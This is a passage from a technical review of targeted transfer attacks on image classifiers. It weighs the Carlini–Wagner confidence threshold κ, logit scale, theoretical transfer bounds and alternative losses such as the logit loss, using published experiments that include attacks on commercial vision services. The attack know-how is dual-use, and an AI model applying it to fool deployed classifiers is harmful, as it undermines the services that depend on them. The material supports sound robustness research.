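In the straight-line model, the victim's slope equals the length of its own margin gradient times the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. *TRS* (2021) builds a lower bound on targeted transfer from that angle. An example counts as transferred only if both models classify the original correctly and both output the target class after the attack. The theorem assumes that the perturbation has an L2 norm of at most ε and that the attack fails on the surrogate with a probability of at most α. It also assumes that both models are β-smooth, meaning that moving the picture by a distance r changes the gradient of the loss by at most βr. The transfer rate is then at least

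(1 − α) − (η_S + η_V) − [ε(1 + α) + c_S(1 − α)] / (c_V + ε) − [ε(1 − α) / (c_V + ε)] · √(2 − 2s).

Here η_S and η_V are the error rates of the surrogate and the victim on ordinary pictures, and s is the lowest cosine similarity between their loss gradients across all pictures and labels. c_S and c_V measure how much the attack changes each model's loss, divided by the length of the gradient and corrected for curvature.

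This formula does not include κ. The closest term is c_S, which falls as the attack lowers the surrogate's loss, so lowering that loss further raises the bound. But the smoothness assumption keeps c_S from falling below −ε. With cross-entropy, there is also little to gain once the target probability is near 1, because the loss is already close to zero.

In the best case, where the attack always works on the surrogate (c_S = −ε) and c_V is close to zero (the paper argues that it is small), the bound simplifies to 1 − (η_S + η_V) − √(2 − 2s). For error rates of 1% each, this guarantees a transfer rate of 53% if s = 0.9 and nothing if s = 0.5. Since s is the minimum over every image and label, it is probably far below 0.5 for two independently trained networks. The theorem shows which properties matter, but it is unlikely to certify transfer between real networks.

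*TRS* also proves an upper limit on the transfer rate, for perturbations small enough that the formula's denominator stays positive. This limit depends on ε, both models' average losses, and the length, smoothness and similarity of their gradients, but not on how well the attack does on the surrogate. Where the limit applies, a higher κ cannot raise the transfer rate above it unless the perturbation grows too.

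In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) also look for the causes of transfer in the models. They name the victim's vulnerability to adversarial examples and the surrogate's complexity as the two main factors, and report that experiments with linear and nonlinear classifiers confirm their analysis. An attacker can't change the victim's vulnerability by choosing κ, but that vulnerability affects how much a higher κ helps. In the straight-line model, a vulnerable victim has a steep slope.

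Jiang and colleagues derive a bound that looks much more like the margin argument. They imagine an ideal classifier whose probabilities reflect what a picture really shows, and treat every victim as an imperfect copy of it. Let γ be the target class's probability minus the highest other probability, according to the ideal classifier. The discrepancy between this classifier and a victim is their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The theorem assumes that the discrepancy, averaged over victims, is at most some constant d, whichever version of the picture the attacker uses. (The paper's symbol for d is κ̄, but it has nothing to do with the confidence threshold κ.)

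The proof is short. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of v can change the probability of any one class by at most √(v/2), so it can reduce the margin by at most √(2v). The victim therefore outputs the target class whenever v is below γ²/2. Markov's inequality limits how often v can be larger than that, which leaves

transfer rate ≥ 1 − 2d/γ².

With d = 0.1, a margin of 0.5 guarantees a transfer rate of 20% and a margin of 0.9 guarantees 75%. Probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the guarantee never exceeds 80% in this case. If d is 0.5 or more, there is no guarantee at any margin.

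This theorem does not support using a high κ. The margin γ belongs to an ideal classifier that nobody can observe, while κ controls the margin on the surrogate. An ordinary adversarial example still looks like the original picture, so the ideal classifier would presumably give it the original label. That would make γ negative and the theorem inapplicable, no matter how large κ was.

Jiang and colleagues raise γ differently. They add a second object, called a carrier, to the background and assume that γ does not fall as the carrier becomes more like the target class. In one version of their attack, the five victim models ranked the target class in their top five for 7.23% of the images when the carrier was some other object, 15.17% when it had a few of the target's features, and 34.23% when it was an instance of the target class. The success rate on ResNet-50 did not reflect these differences,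 staying between 96.5% and 98.3% throughout.

Much of that increase does not come from the attack. Averaged over three versions of the attack, the victim models ranked the target class in their top five for 47% of the pictures that contained a real instance of it, but they already did so for 36% before the attack began. The results support adding visible features of the target class, but are weak evidence about whether optimizing harder against a surrogate improves transfer.

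### The sweep by Carlini and Wagner

Testing a high threshold directly means making a batch of examples at each of several values of κ and counting how many transfer. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks, each on half of the MNIST training images, and used one as the surrogate and the other as the victim. As they raised κ from 0 to 40, the transfer rate rose linearly until κ = 20 and then stayed near 100%.

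The straight-line model predicts this pattern if the break-even value of κ differs from picture to picture. A steady rise up to 20 means that the break-even values are spread fairly evenly between 0 and 20, with hardly any above. This experiment shows no sign of later steps undoing what earlier ones achieved.

The experiment also tested close to the easiest case for transfer. Both networks had the same architecture and learned the same ten-class task from the same kind of pictures. The attack had no limit on distortion, so the examples made with κ = 20 had larger perturbations than those made with κ = 0. The sweep shows that raising κ improves transfer when the attacker can accept more distortion, but it can't show whether the improvement came from placing examples deeper inside the target class or simply from changing them more.

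Carlini and Wagner then repeated the sweep on a network protected by defensive distillation. In this defence, the developer first trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature T before the softmax. The developer then trains a second network of the same architecture to reproduce the first one's output probabilities, again at temperature T, and deploys it with the temperature set back to 1. The defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Examples made on an ordinary network still transferred to a network distilled at T = 100, but the transfer rate reached 100% only at κ = 40.

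Carlini and Wagner give no reason why the distilled victim needed twice the threshold. Its logits were much larger, with a mean L1 norm of 482 against 5.8 for the ordinary network, but scale alone can't explain the difference, because multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number never changes the label it assigns. The distilled network's decision boundary must lie further from the original input, or its margin must rise more slowly along the path the attack takes on the surrogate.

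The logit norms show that subtracting the distilled victim's margin from the surrogate's mostly measures the difference in scale, which is a problem for the margin-difference argument. Anyone applying the guarantee to such a pair should first divide the victim's logits by a constant, here about 83, to make the margins comparable.

### High-confidence examples as a test of defences

Carlini and Wagner drew a general test for defences from this result. A defence that only makes the gradients useless, as distillation did, remains vulnerable to examples made on an undefended model, so a robust defence must also stop transfer. They ask developers to make high-confidence examples on an undefended model and show that these fail on the defended one. The test needs no gradients from the defended model.

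Examples made with a low κ barely cross the surrogate's boundary and may fail even on an undefended victim, so their failure on a defended one is weak evidence that the defense works. A developer who stopped at κ = 20, where the attack already succeeded against the undefended victim, would have overestimated distillation's strength. Raising κ until the transfer rate levels off avoids that error.

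But the test also needs a limit on distortion, and Carlini and Wagner do not set one. With a high enough threshold and no limit, an attack might turn a handwritten 3 into something a person would read as an 8. A network that outputs 8 for that picture is right, so the developer should not count the output as a failure of the defence.

### The ADMM sweep and the upper limit on κ

In *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2018) extended the sweep beyond κ = 40. ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, splits an optimisation problem into two easier ones. In their attack, one keeps the perturbation small and the other lowers the hinge loss on the logits. The algorithm alternates between them until their solutions agree. For each value of κ, they made 9,000 adversarial MNIST examples with this attack and 9,000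 with the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, using an undefended network as the surrogate. The victim was again a network distilled at T = 100.

At low κ, almost no ADMM examples fooled the distilled network. The success rate rose with κ and peaked at κ = 50, where it was nearly 98% for randomly chosen target classes. Above 50, it fell for both the randomly chosen and the hardest target classes.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of making such examples. At very high κ, the attack often fails even on the undefended surrogate, and their success rate counts these cases as failures. If the attack produces an example for 70% of the pictures and 99% of those examples transfer, the reported rate is 69%. If they are right, an example that reaches κ = 60 may transfer at least as well as one that reaches κ = 50. But their figures do not separate failures on the surrogate from failures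 on the victim, so transfer itself may also decline somewhat.

Some limit of this kind is unavoidable because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so each picture has a maximum margin that any change can produce on a given surrogate. If κ exceeds that maximum, no optimiser can find an example that reaches it. If κ is lower, a better optimiser may find examples that a weaker one misses, which could explain why the ADMM attack did better than the Carlini–Wagner attack above κ = 40. Zhao and colleagues take the gap as evidence of better transfer, but it may be partly because the ADMM attack found more examples.

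An attacker with a fixed distortion budget can avoid choosing κ by making the surrogate misclassify with as large a margin as the budget allows. This is a maximum-confidence attack, the opposite of a minimum-distance attack with κ = 0. *D-CAPTCHA++* (Nguyen-Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used one against a system that screens phone calls for faked voices by asking the caller to perform a task such as humming a tune, citing earlier work for the claim that high-confidence examples transfer more often. The attack succeeded about 32% of the time against the detector of fake voices and 31% against the classifier that checks the task. High confidence clearly did not guarantee transfer here, but these figures don't show how a less confident attack would have done.

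### The age of the evidence

The two sweeps are from 2016 and 2018, and both used MNIST. The network in the ADMM experiments had four convolutional and two fully connected layers. By comparison, *RaPA* includes surrogates with 198 million and 300 million parameters, and Jiang and colleagues tested their examples on victims as different as VGG-19 and Swin-B, but neither study varied κ. A brief search found no κ sweeps from 2025 or 2026 on current architectures.

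The thresholds of 20 and 40 are therefore specific to those small networks and are not good defaults for other models. On a modern ImageNet classifier, the same κ may require a much smaller or larger perturbation. The networks in each MNIST pair also shared an architecture, so their gradients were probably more similar than those of two unrelated networks. In the straight-line model, more similar gradients correspond to a victim with slope 4 rather than 1 or 0, and when the slope is 0, raising κ only adds distortion.

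## The case that the logit threshold predicts transfer poorly

A logit has no fixed unit. Multiplying every weight and bias in a classifier's last layer by 10 makes all its logits, and the margins between them, ten times as large, but the network still outputs the same label for every picture. An attacker who sets κ = 5 on both versions will get two very different examples from what is in effect the same surrogate.

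### One κ on surrogates of different scale

The attack in the earlier example takes up to 20 sign steps, starting at a margin of −3 and gaining 0.7 per step. Sign steps don't depend on the size of the gradient, so on a rescaled copy of the surrogate the attack follows the same path and only the stopping point changes. The table assumes a perturbation limit too loose to affect the attack.

| Surrogate | Starting margin | Gain per step | Steps taken with κ = 5 | Final margin in the original's units |
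|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −3 | 0.7 | 12 | 5.4 |
| Logits × 10 | −30 | 7 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Logits ÷ 10 | −0.3 | 0.07 | all 20 | 11 |

On a model with large logits, an attack with κ = 5 produces an example that barely crosses the decision boundary, while on a model with small logits, the same attack never reaches the threshold and uses every step. If depth inside the wrong class helps transfer, these attacks will transfer at different rates even though κ is the same.

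Real networks can differ by more than this. Carlini and Wagner's distilled MNIST network had logits about 83 times as large as the ordinary network's (a mean L1 norm of 482 against 5.8), because its logits were divided by the temperature during training and it learned to compensate by making them larger.

A margin cannot exceed the L1 norm of the logits, so κ = 20 on the ordinary network requires an L1 norm more than three times its usual value. On the distilled network, the probabilities of all the losing classes usually round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, which requires a margin of roughly 90 to 100. If the distilled network is the surrogate, κ = 20 therefore requires a smaller margin than the network gives most unaltered digits.

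Logits can also be unusually small. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, examined 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. Two of them had logits so close to zero that even their most confident prediction had a probability below 0.51. With ten classes, that means a margin of at most about 2.2, less than half of κ = 5. An attacker who copies a value of κ from a paper therefore needs to know the logit scale of that paper's surrogate.

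### A test on four commercial services

The κ sweeps by Carlini and Wagner and by Zhao and colleagues used victim models that the researchers had trained themselves. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) instead attacked commercial image services whose architectures and training data are not public: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud.

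The study had two tasks, recognising objects from ten ImageNet classes and recognising gender in photographs of faces. Google's service did not support the gender task. For each task, Mao and colleagues started from 200 pictures. They combined nine attacks with surrogates that differed in architecture, depth, pretraining and training data, which gave 180 settings and 36,000 adversarial examples.

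These services return several labels with scores, drawn from vocabularies far larger than ten classes. For one photograph of a baseball, AWS gave "Sports" a higher score than "Baseball". Mao and colleagues therefore listed by hand the labels they would accept for each class on each service. They ignored labels with scores below 50% on Google and AWS or below 10% on Aliyun and Baidu. An object example counted as misclassified if none of the remaining labels was accepted for its original class, so any wrong answer counted towards the transfer rate. Averaged over the settings with ResNet surrogates, the rate was 23.2% on Google, 19.3% on Baidu, 7.1% on AWS and 6.4% on Aliyun.

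### The logit gap and the softmax gap

Mao and colleagues measured the surrogate's confidence on every finished example in two ways. The scaling-sensitive κ (SSK) is the margin, or the wrong class's logit minus the next highest logit. The scaling-insensitive κ (SIK) is the difference between the same two classes' softmax probabilities. In the three-class example, the altered picture has an SSK of 3 and an SIK of 0.946 − 0.047 = 0.899.

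Mao and colleagues sorted the examples into five bins by each measure and compared each bin's share of the successful examples with its share of all examples. If a bin holds 20% of all examples but 30% of the successful ones, its success rate is 1.5 times the average. Success rose almost linearly with SIK. A larger SSK made no clear difference on AWS or Aliyun. In a linear regression on the bins, the coefficient was 0.010 for SIK (p = 0.002) and 0.005 for SSK (p = 0.303). They conclude that the softmax gap is a good measure of confidence for transfer and that the logit gap is not.

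The two p-values exaggerate the difference between SSK and SIK. The confidence interval for SSK (−0.005 to 0.015) contains the whole interval for SIK (0.004 to 0.014), so the data are compatible with equal slopes. The regression also has at most 20 data points, with five bins per service. Mao and colleagues add that the residuals in their regressions were not normally distributed. The p-values depend on normality, though they expect little bias from this.

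SIK is also less independent of scale than its name suggests. With two classes, it follows directly from the margin:

SIK = tanh(SSK / 2).

A margin of 0.5 gives an SIK of 0.24, a margin of 5 gives 0.99, and a margin of 50 gives 1 to many decimal places. Multiplying the logits by 10 therefore greatly increases the SIK of a weak example but barely changes that of a confident one.

The discussion of these results names only AWS, Aliyun and Baidu, so the examples in the regressions probably came from the gender task, which has two classes. If they did, this formula means that SIK and SSK put all the examples in the same order, even examples from different surrogates, and any difference between the two regressions must come from where the bin edges fall. Five equal-width bins of SIK would put every margin above 2.2 in the top bin and spread the smaller margins over the other four. Equal-width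 bins of SSK would put nearly all the small margins in the lowest bin. Both results would then fit a success rate that rises over the first few units of margin and then levels off. Carlini and Wagner's curve on MNIST also has this shape, with a longer rise.

### Raising κ from 60 to 200

Mao and colleagues also varied κ directly, running the Carlini–Wagner attack at several thresholds on four surrogates and sending the examples to AWS and Baidu. A higher κ did not always help. With one surrogate, the transfer rate to AWS did not improve as κ rose from 60 to 200, and the attack found roughly a quarter fewer examples because its fixed number of iterations was no longer enough to reach the threshold on every picture.

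The pictures that dropped out were presumably harder to attack. If the easier pictures also transfer better, the flat rate may hide a slight decline. But a margin of 60 is far beyond the point where the softmax output rounds to 1, so a flat curve from there onward is no evidence against raising κ from 0 to 20.

The study's conclusion that κ is not a good tool for increasing transfer is also in tension with one of its caveats. In the main comparison of attacks, where the Carlini–Wagner attack ranked low, Mao and colleagues set its κ to 0 because the other attacks have no such setting. They warn that their conclusions about the attacks hold only for the hyperparameters they chose, and that "choosing a large κ may be preferable for attackers".

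### Distortion as a rival explanation

Mao and colleagues also examined how transfer varied with distortion. In the object task, the L2 norm of the perturbation had a correlation above 0.8 with the misclassification rate. For the L∞ norm the correlation was at most 0.41, and it turned slightly negative once they removed the part of the L∞ norm shared with the L2 norm.

A correlation across attacks could have other causes, so the researchers tested the L2 norm directly with perturbations that used no gradient. They raised or lowered each pixel value by 0.1 at random, and drew new perturbations until the surrogate misclassified the picture or they had made 1,000 attempts. These perturbations have the largest L2 norm possible for an L∞ norm of 0.1, and a PSNR of about 20 decibels. Google misclassified 39.1% of the resulting pictures, Baidu 36.7%, Aliyun 25.4% and AWS 16.5%, far above the averages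 for the 180 settings.

The services might have misclassified many pictures with this much noise even if the noise had not fooled the surrogate. A second batch of random perturbations, chosen without a surrogate, would show how much the surrogate contributed.

The finding raises the possibility that a high κ increases transfer mainly by enlarging the perturbation. *TREND* (2020), a study of how to build robust ensembles, found that raising κ in the Carlini–Wagner attack increased both transfer and the size of the perturbation. At κ = 0, the attack tended to produce low-confidence examples tailored to one network.

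### When the softmax output saturates

Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, nearly reached the opposite conclusion about the softmax. They took 2,500 ImageNet pictures that AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all classified correctly, and used each network in turn as the surrogate for the other two. Their attack raised the target class's logit for 500 steps, and the only limit on distortion was that pixel values had to stay valid. After every step they recorded the surrogate's highest logit, its probability and whether the picture fooled the victim. They do not specify whether the victim had to output the same wrong class.

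The probability jumped to 100% almost immediately and stayed there while the logits kept rising and more examples transferred. In one illustration, ResNet-50 labels three altered pictures of an arctic fox "radio" with 100% confidence, but the target logits are about 100, 500 and 4,000. The highest logit for any unaltered picture in ImageNet's validation set is about 52.

Another version of the attack raised the logits of two wrong classes together and kept them nearly equal. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, the highest softmax probability stayed at about 0.6 while transfer continued to rise. Judging these examples by their softmax output would make them seem weak.

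The curves overstate the transfer rates. For each pair of networks, Ozbulak and colleagues removed the 200 to 500 examples that had not transferred after 500 steps, so every curve ends at 100%. Without this filter, the final rates would be between 80% and 92%. Distortion could also grow during the attack, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of higher logits from that of a larger perturbation.

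These results don't clearly support κ either, because Ozbulak and colleagues plotted the highest logit, not the margin. In the two-class attack, nearly all the probability belongs to two classes, and a split of 0.6 to 0.4 corresponds to a margin of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The margin therefore stayed as flat as the probability, and an attacker who judged these examples by κ would have made the same mistake as one who used the softmax.

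The height of a single logit is an imperfect measure because adding the same number to every logit changes that height but not the label or the probabilities. Ozbulak and colleagues describe logits as better clues than the softmax output but "not sufficient", because the logits were lower when the attack targeted several classes.

### Can both findings hold?

Mao and colleagues report that the softmax gap predicts transfer and the logit gap does not, while Ozbulak and colleagues argue that the softmax output is uninformative and the logits are a better guide. Both could be right, though the following explanation is untested. The softmax might help to compare examples from surrogates whose logits differ in scale, because it moves all confident examples close to 1. Logits might help within a single surrogate, where the scale is fixed and the softmax has saturated.

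The first half of the conjecture is true only for confident examples. Suppose two surrogates are identical except that one's logits are ten times as large. If a picture has margins of 6 and 60, its two-class softmax gaps are 0.995 and 1, so the softmax correctly shows almost no difference between the surrogates. With margins of 0.5 and 5, the gaps are 0.24 and 0.99, so the softmax wrongly shows a large difference. If the regressions by Mao and colleagues used the gender task, a correction for scale cannot explain their result, because with two classes the logit margin and the softmax gap rank every example identically.

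The AWS test counts against the second half. It used one surrogate at a time, and the softmax had saturated well before κ = 60, yet raising κ to 200 did not improve transfer with one of the surrogates. The attacks may explain the difference from the 2018 results. Ozbulak and colleagues let the perturbation grow freely, while the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches κ. If distortion was the main cause of transfer, the logits in the 2018 experiment would have risen with it without contributing much. This explanation holds only if the perturbations sent to AWS grew little between κ = 60 and κ = 200, which their L2 norms could confirm.

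The two studies are easier to reconcile if a larger margin improves transfer up to some level that depends on the surrogate and the victim. Below that level, the softmax gap and the logit gap both help predict transfer. Above it, the softmax gap is constant, but the logit gap can keep growing whether or not transfer improves.

### Margins without a unit

An attacker can remove the effect of scale by dividing the margin by another difference between logits, so that any common factor cancels. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, do this in their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. For an untargeted attack, which tries to raise it, the loss is

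DLR = −(zₛ − highest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where zₛ is the true class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the three-class example, DLR is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = −0.75 on the original picture and −(3 − 6)/(6 − 1) = 0.6 on the altered one. Multiplying all the logits by 10, or adding 7 to each, changes neither value. The targeted version is

Targeted-DLR = −(zₛ − zₜ) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)).

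It is positive when the target class leads the true class, although some other class may still lead both.

DLR would make a poor confidence threshold. It equals 1 when the true class, the target class and the remaining class have logits of 1, 1.1 and 1, and also when they have logits of 1, 21 and 1, although the margin is 200 times as large in the second case. The denominator grows with the margin, so the ratio shows whether the label has changed but not how far the image is past the boundary.

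Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss to test defences and measured its success on the attacked model itself. On 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks, the Carlini–Wagner loss was up to 21% worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5% better. Schwinn and colleagues found a larger gap on one of their two networks with tiny logits. That network classified 47.8% of the attacked pictures correctly under the Carlini–Wagner loss and 21.3% under DLR. Rescaling its logits before the softmax reduced its accuracy under a cross-entropy attack from 52.3% to 18.3%.

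Logit scale can therefore make an attack fail on the model whose gradients it uses. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point* (2023) traces some failed attacks to rounding errors in the gradient. The relative size of these errors depends on the gap between the two largest logits. A surrogate with such errors will also be a poor source of transferable examples, but a brief search found no study of whether DLR improves transfer.

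*Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tests transfer for a related method, which divides all the logits by the gap between the top two before computing cross-entropy. This fixes the gap at 1 whatever the scale of the surrogate's logits, so the target probability stays below 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, and the gradient cannot fade as it does in ordinary cross-entropy. The paper reports better targeted transfer on ImageNet than with earlier attacks. The improvement may have little to do with cancelling the surrogate's logit scale, because dividing the logits by a fixed temperature, which delays the fading but does not cancel that scale, also improved transfer. Weng and colleagues note, however, that the best temperature could differ between surrogates.

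### Tuning κ for each surrogate

Researchers who favour a high threshold can reply that attackers can solve the scale problem by choosing a different κ for each surrogate. The attacker could measure the margins of a few hundred unaltered pictures that the surrogate classifies correctly, and set κ to a multiple of the median margin. If the median is 8 on one network and 80 on a copy with logits ten times as large, a multiple of 2 gives thresholds of 16 and 160. A sign-step attack then stops at the same picture on both networks.

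This removes a common factor, but two unrelated networks with the same median margin may still need different thresholds. The attacker can find a suitable threshold by testing a range of κ values on a second local model and choosing the smallest at which the transfer rate levels off. This requires another trained model, but public ImageNet models are easy to obtain.

The κ needed for transfer also depends on the victim model. Carlini and Wagner's distilled victim needed twice the κ of the ordinary one, so an attacker who tuned κ on the ordinary victim would have set it too low for the distilled one. A commercial service may differ from any local model in ways the attacker cannot measure. The attacker can allow for this by choosing a κ well above the value where transfer between local models levels off, but this increases distortion and the number of pictures for which the attack finds no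 adversarial example.

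## The case for a loss that never stops

An attacker who tunes κ for each surrogate still has to guess how much margin will fool an unseen victim model. Researchers who study targeted transfer have proposed dropping the threshold instead. They argue that any loss that flattens ends the search too soon, whether abruptly, like the hinge at κ, or gradually, like cross-entropy as the target probability nears 1. They propose that the attack keep strengthening the target class until it runs out of steps, with ε as the only limit on the perturbation.

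The simplest loss of this kind is the logit loss, −zₜ, where zₜ is the target class's logit. Raising that logit by 1 lowers the loss by 1, however high the logit already is.

### The gradient on the target logit

The table gives the derivative of each loss with respect to the target's logit in the three-class example. The logits are in the order true class, target class, other class.

| Logits | Margin | Cross-entropy | Hinge, κ = 5 | Logit loss |
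|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | −3 | −0.953 | −1 | −1 |
| 3, 6, 1 | 3 | −0.054 | −1 | −1 |
| 2, 7.5, 1 | 5.5 | −0.006 | 0 | −1 |

Between the first row and the last, the cross-entropy derivative shrinks by a factor of about 170 and the hinge's vanishes.

The losses also treat the non-target classes differently. The hinge pushes down the highest non-target logit, and cross-entropy pushes down every non-target logit in proportion to its class's probability. The logit loss depends only on the target's logit, so it can fall while the margin between the target and the strongest other class shrinks. If a step raises the target's logit from 6 to 7 and the true class's from 3 to 4.5, the logit loss falls by 1, but the margin shrinks from 3 to 2.5.

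### Poincaré distance and a triplet loss

In *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (2020), Li, Deng and colleagues attributed the poor transfer of targeted examples to two faults in cross-entropy. (This is a different Li from the one whose group put κ into the stop condition.) First, the gradient shrinks as the attack succeeds, so the momentum accumulated from earlier steps dominates and successive perturbations become nearly parallel, which they call "noise curing". Second, the loss has no term that explicitly pushes the example away from the true class, so the victim model may still output the original label.

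For the first fault, they replaced cross-entropy with a distance from hyperbolic geometry, the Poincaré distance:

d(u, v) = arccosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²))).

Here u is the vector of logits divided by its L1 norm, and v is a vector with 1 for the target class and 0 elsewhere. This distance stretches without limit near the surface of the unit ball, where v lies, so the gradient should grow as u approaches v. Because the distance to a point on the surface is infinite, Li and colleagues subtract 0.0001 from the 1 in v. The gradient with respect to the image, averaged over ten pictures, grew slightly over 20 steps with this loss and shrank with cross-entropy.

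For the second fault, they added a triplet loss, which compares the target class with the true class:

[D(z, target) − D(z, true) + γ]⁺, where D(z, i) = 1 − |zᵢ| / ‖z‖₂.

The combined loss, Po+Trip, adds a triplet term to the Poincaré loss, with γ set to 0.007 and a weight of 0.01. The triplet term is a hinge with a threshold. With logits of 3, 6 and 1, it goes flat once the target leads the true class by about 0.05, just past the boundary between them. This small part of the loss then stops affecting the attack, while the Poincaré part continues to increase the target's lead.

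Li and colleagues made targeted examples on five ImageNet networks by averaging their logits, then tested them on a sixth network, the victim. They used 1,000 images, an L∞ limit of 16/255, 20 steps and the random resizing of DI²-FGSM. Averaged over six choices of victim, the victim output the target class for 29.1% of the examples made with cross-entropy, 35.9% with the Poincaré distance and 38.0% with Po+Trip.

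Success on the five surrogates also rose, from 81.2% to 88.2%. The cross-entropy attack had evidently not finished after 20 steps, so some of the improvement in transfer may come from a faster attack.

### The logit loss with 300 steps

In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) argued that researchers had been stopping targeted attacks too early. (This Zhao did not write the ADMM study.) Most earlier work used 20 steps or fewer, which is usually enough for untargeted attacks, but Zhao and colleagues ran up to 300 with cross-entropy, Po+Trip and the logit loss.

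All three attacks used momentum, random resizing and a filter that smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels. The L∞ limit was again 16/255, and the step size was two brightness levels. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures for which the victim model output the target class after 20, 100 and 300 steps.

| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
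| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6 | 26.7 / 53.0 / 54.7 | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4 | 18.8 / 34.2 / 34.4 | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1 | 2.9 / 6.0 / 5.9 | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4 | 10.1 / 14.7 / 14.7 | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7 |
| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.7 | 3.6 / 11.7 / 13.2 |
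| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.8 / 2.5 / 2.9 | 0.8 / 3.1 / 3.3 | 1.2 / 2.8 / 5.3 |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the choice of loss made little difference to attack success on DenseNet-121 after 20 steps. After 300 steps, the logit loss had a success rate 30 percentage points higher than cross-entropy. Both losses succeeded fully on ResNet-50, so measuring success only on the surrogate would have missed this difference.

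The longer runs also cast doubt on the earlier result for Po+Trip. In a test much like Li's, with each of six networks used in turn as the victim, Po+Trip beat cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8% to 51.6%) but lost to it after 100 (84.4% to 87.7%). The logit loss reached 88.1%, negligibly better than cross-entropy. The choice of loss may have mattered so little because most victims had an architecture closely related to that of a surrogate. When Zhao and colleagues used surrogates with architectures unlike the victim's, the logit loss was again far ahead.

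The logit loss's lead over cross-entropy also depended on the target class. When the target was the class the model ranked last for the original picture, attacks using the logit loss transferred 52.8% of the time, compared with 25.1% for cross-entropy. When the target was the second-ranked class, cross-entropy did better, at 89.9% compared with 83.8%. A rerun by Weng and colleagues in 2023 nearly reproduced the logit loss figures but found much lower ones for cross-entropy, 77.4% for the second-ranked class and 7.0% for the last, so cross-entropy's advantage on the second-ranked class may not be reliable.

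Zhao and colleagues also tested 100 pictures on Google Cloud Vision, using four surrogates together. The target class appeared among the ten highest-scoring labels for 18 pictures with the logit loss, 8 with Po+Trip and 7 with cross-entropy.

### The one comparison with a Carlini–Wagner loss

Zhao and colleagues report that, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the Carlini–Wagner loss did 20% worse on average than the logit loss. They don't give κ, so the hinge may have gone flat early in the attack or not at all. They also don't say whether the 20% is in percentage points or a relative difference.

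They suspect that the Carlini–Wagner loss lowers the logits of other classes at the expense of a higher target logit. This explanation does not involve flattening. If it is right, a hinge would do worse even with a threshold too high to reach.

Over the three victims in the table, the logit loss averaged 48.2% after 300 steps from ResNet-50, and cross-entropy averaged 25.7%. Assuming Zhao and colleagues averaged over the same victims and steps, the Carlini–Wagner loss scored 38.6% if their "20%" is relative to the logit loss's score, and 28.2% if it means percentage points. Either way, it beat cross-entropy, which has no threshold.

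To find out whether the threshold does harm, someone would have to run the hinge at, say, κ = 5, 20, 50 and 200 with the same 300 steps. The main loss comparisons by Li, Zhao and Weng do not include such a sweep.

### Temperature as a soft threshold

Weng and colleagues tracked the margin during a long attack, using 50 examples made on ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the margin rose quickly and then stayed at about 10, while the target's logit and its rivals' logits fell together. Under Po+Trip, the margin levelled off similarly. The Poincaré distance uses only the proportions of the logits, so doubling them all would double the margin without lowering that loss. Under the logit loss, the margin kept growing for all 300 steps, although the rivals' logits also rose considerably.

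The first remedy was to divide the logits by a temperature T before computing cross-entropy. The derivative with respect to the target's logit is then (qₜ − 1)/T, where qₜ is the softened target probability. With T = 5, the derivative roughly halves, from −0.145 on the original image in the three-class example to −0.075 at a margin of 5.5, while ordinary cross-entropy loses more than 99% of its gradient.

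A temperature T delays the fading of the gradient but does not prevent it. Leaving aside the constant factor 1/T, the derivative falls to 0.01 when the margin reaches 4.6T if the target has a single close rival, or 11.5T if 999 rivals are tied. For ordinary cross-entropy (T = 1), the range is 4.6 to 11.5, which fits the observed plateau at about 10. For T = 5, it is 23 to 57. T therefore works as a soft version of κ, and Weng's experiments with different temperatures are the closest this line of work comes to a κ sweep. The table shows the percentage of examples that DenseNet-121 assigned to the target class after 300 steps, averaged over five runs.

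| Loss | From ResNet-50 | From VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 42.7 | 0.3 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 67.7 | 1.6 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8 | 7.8 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 77.0 | 11.7 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 74.3 | 13.8 |
| Logit loss | 71.8 | 13.9 |

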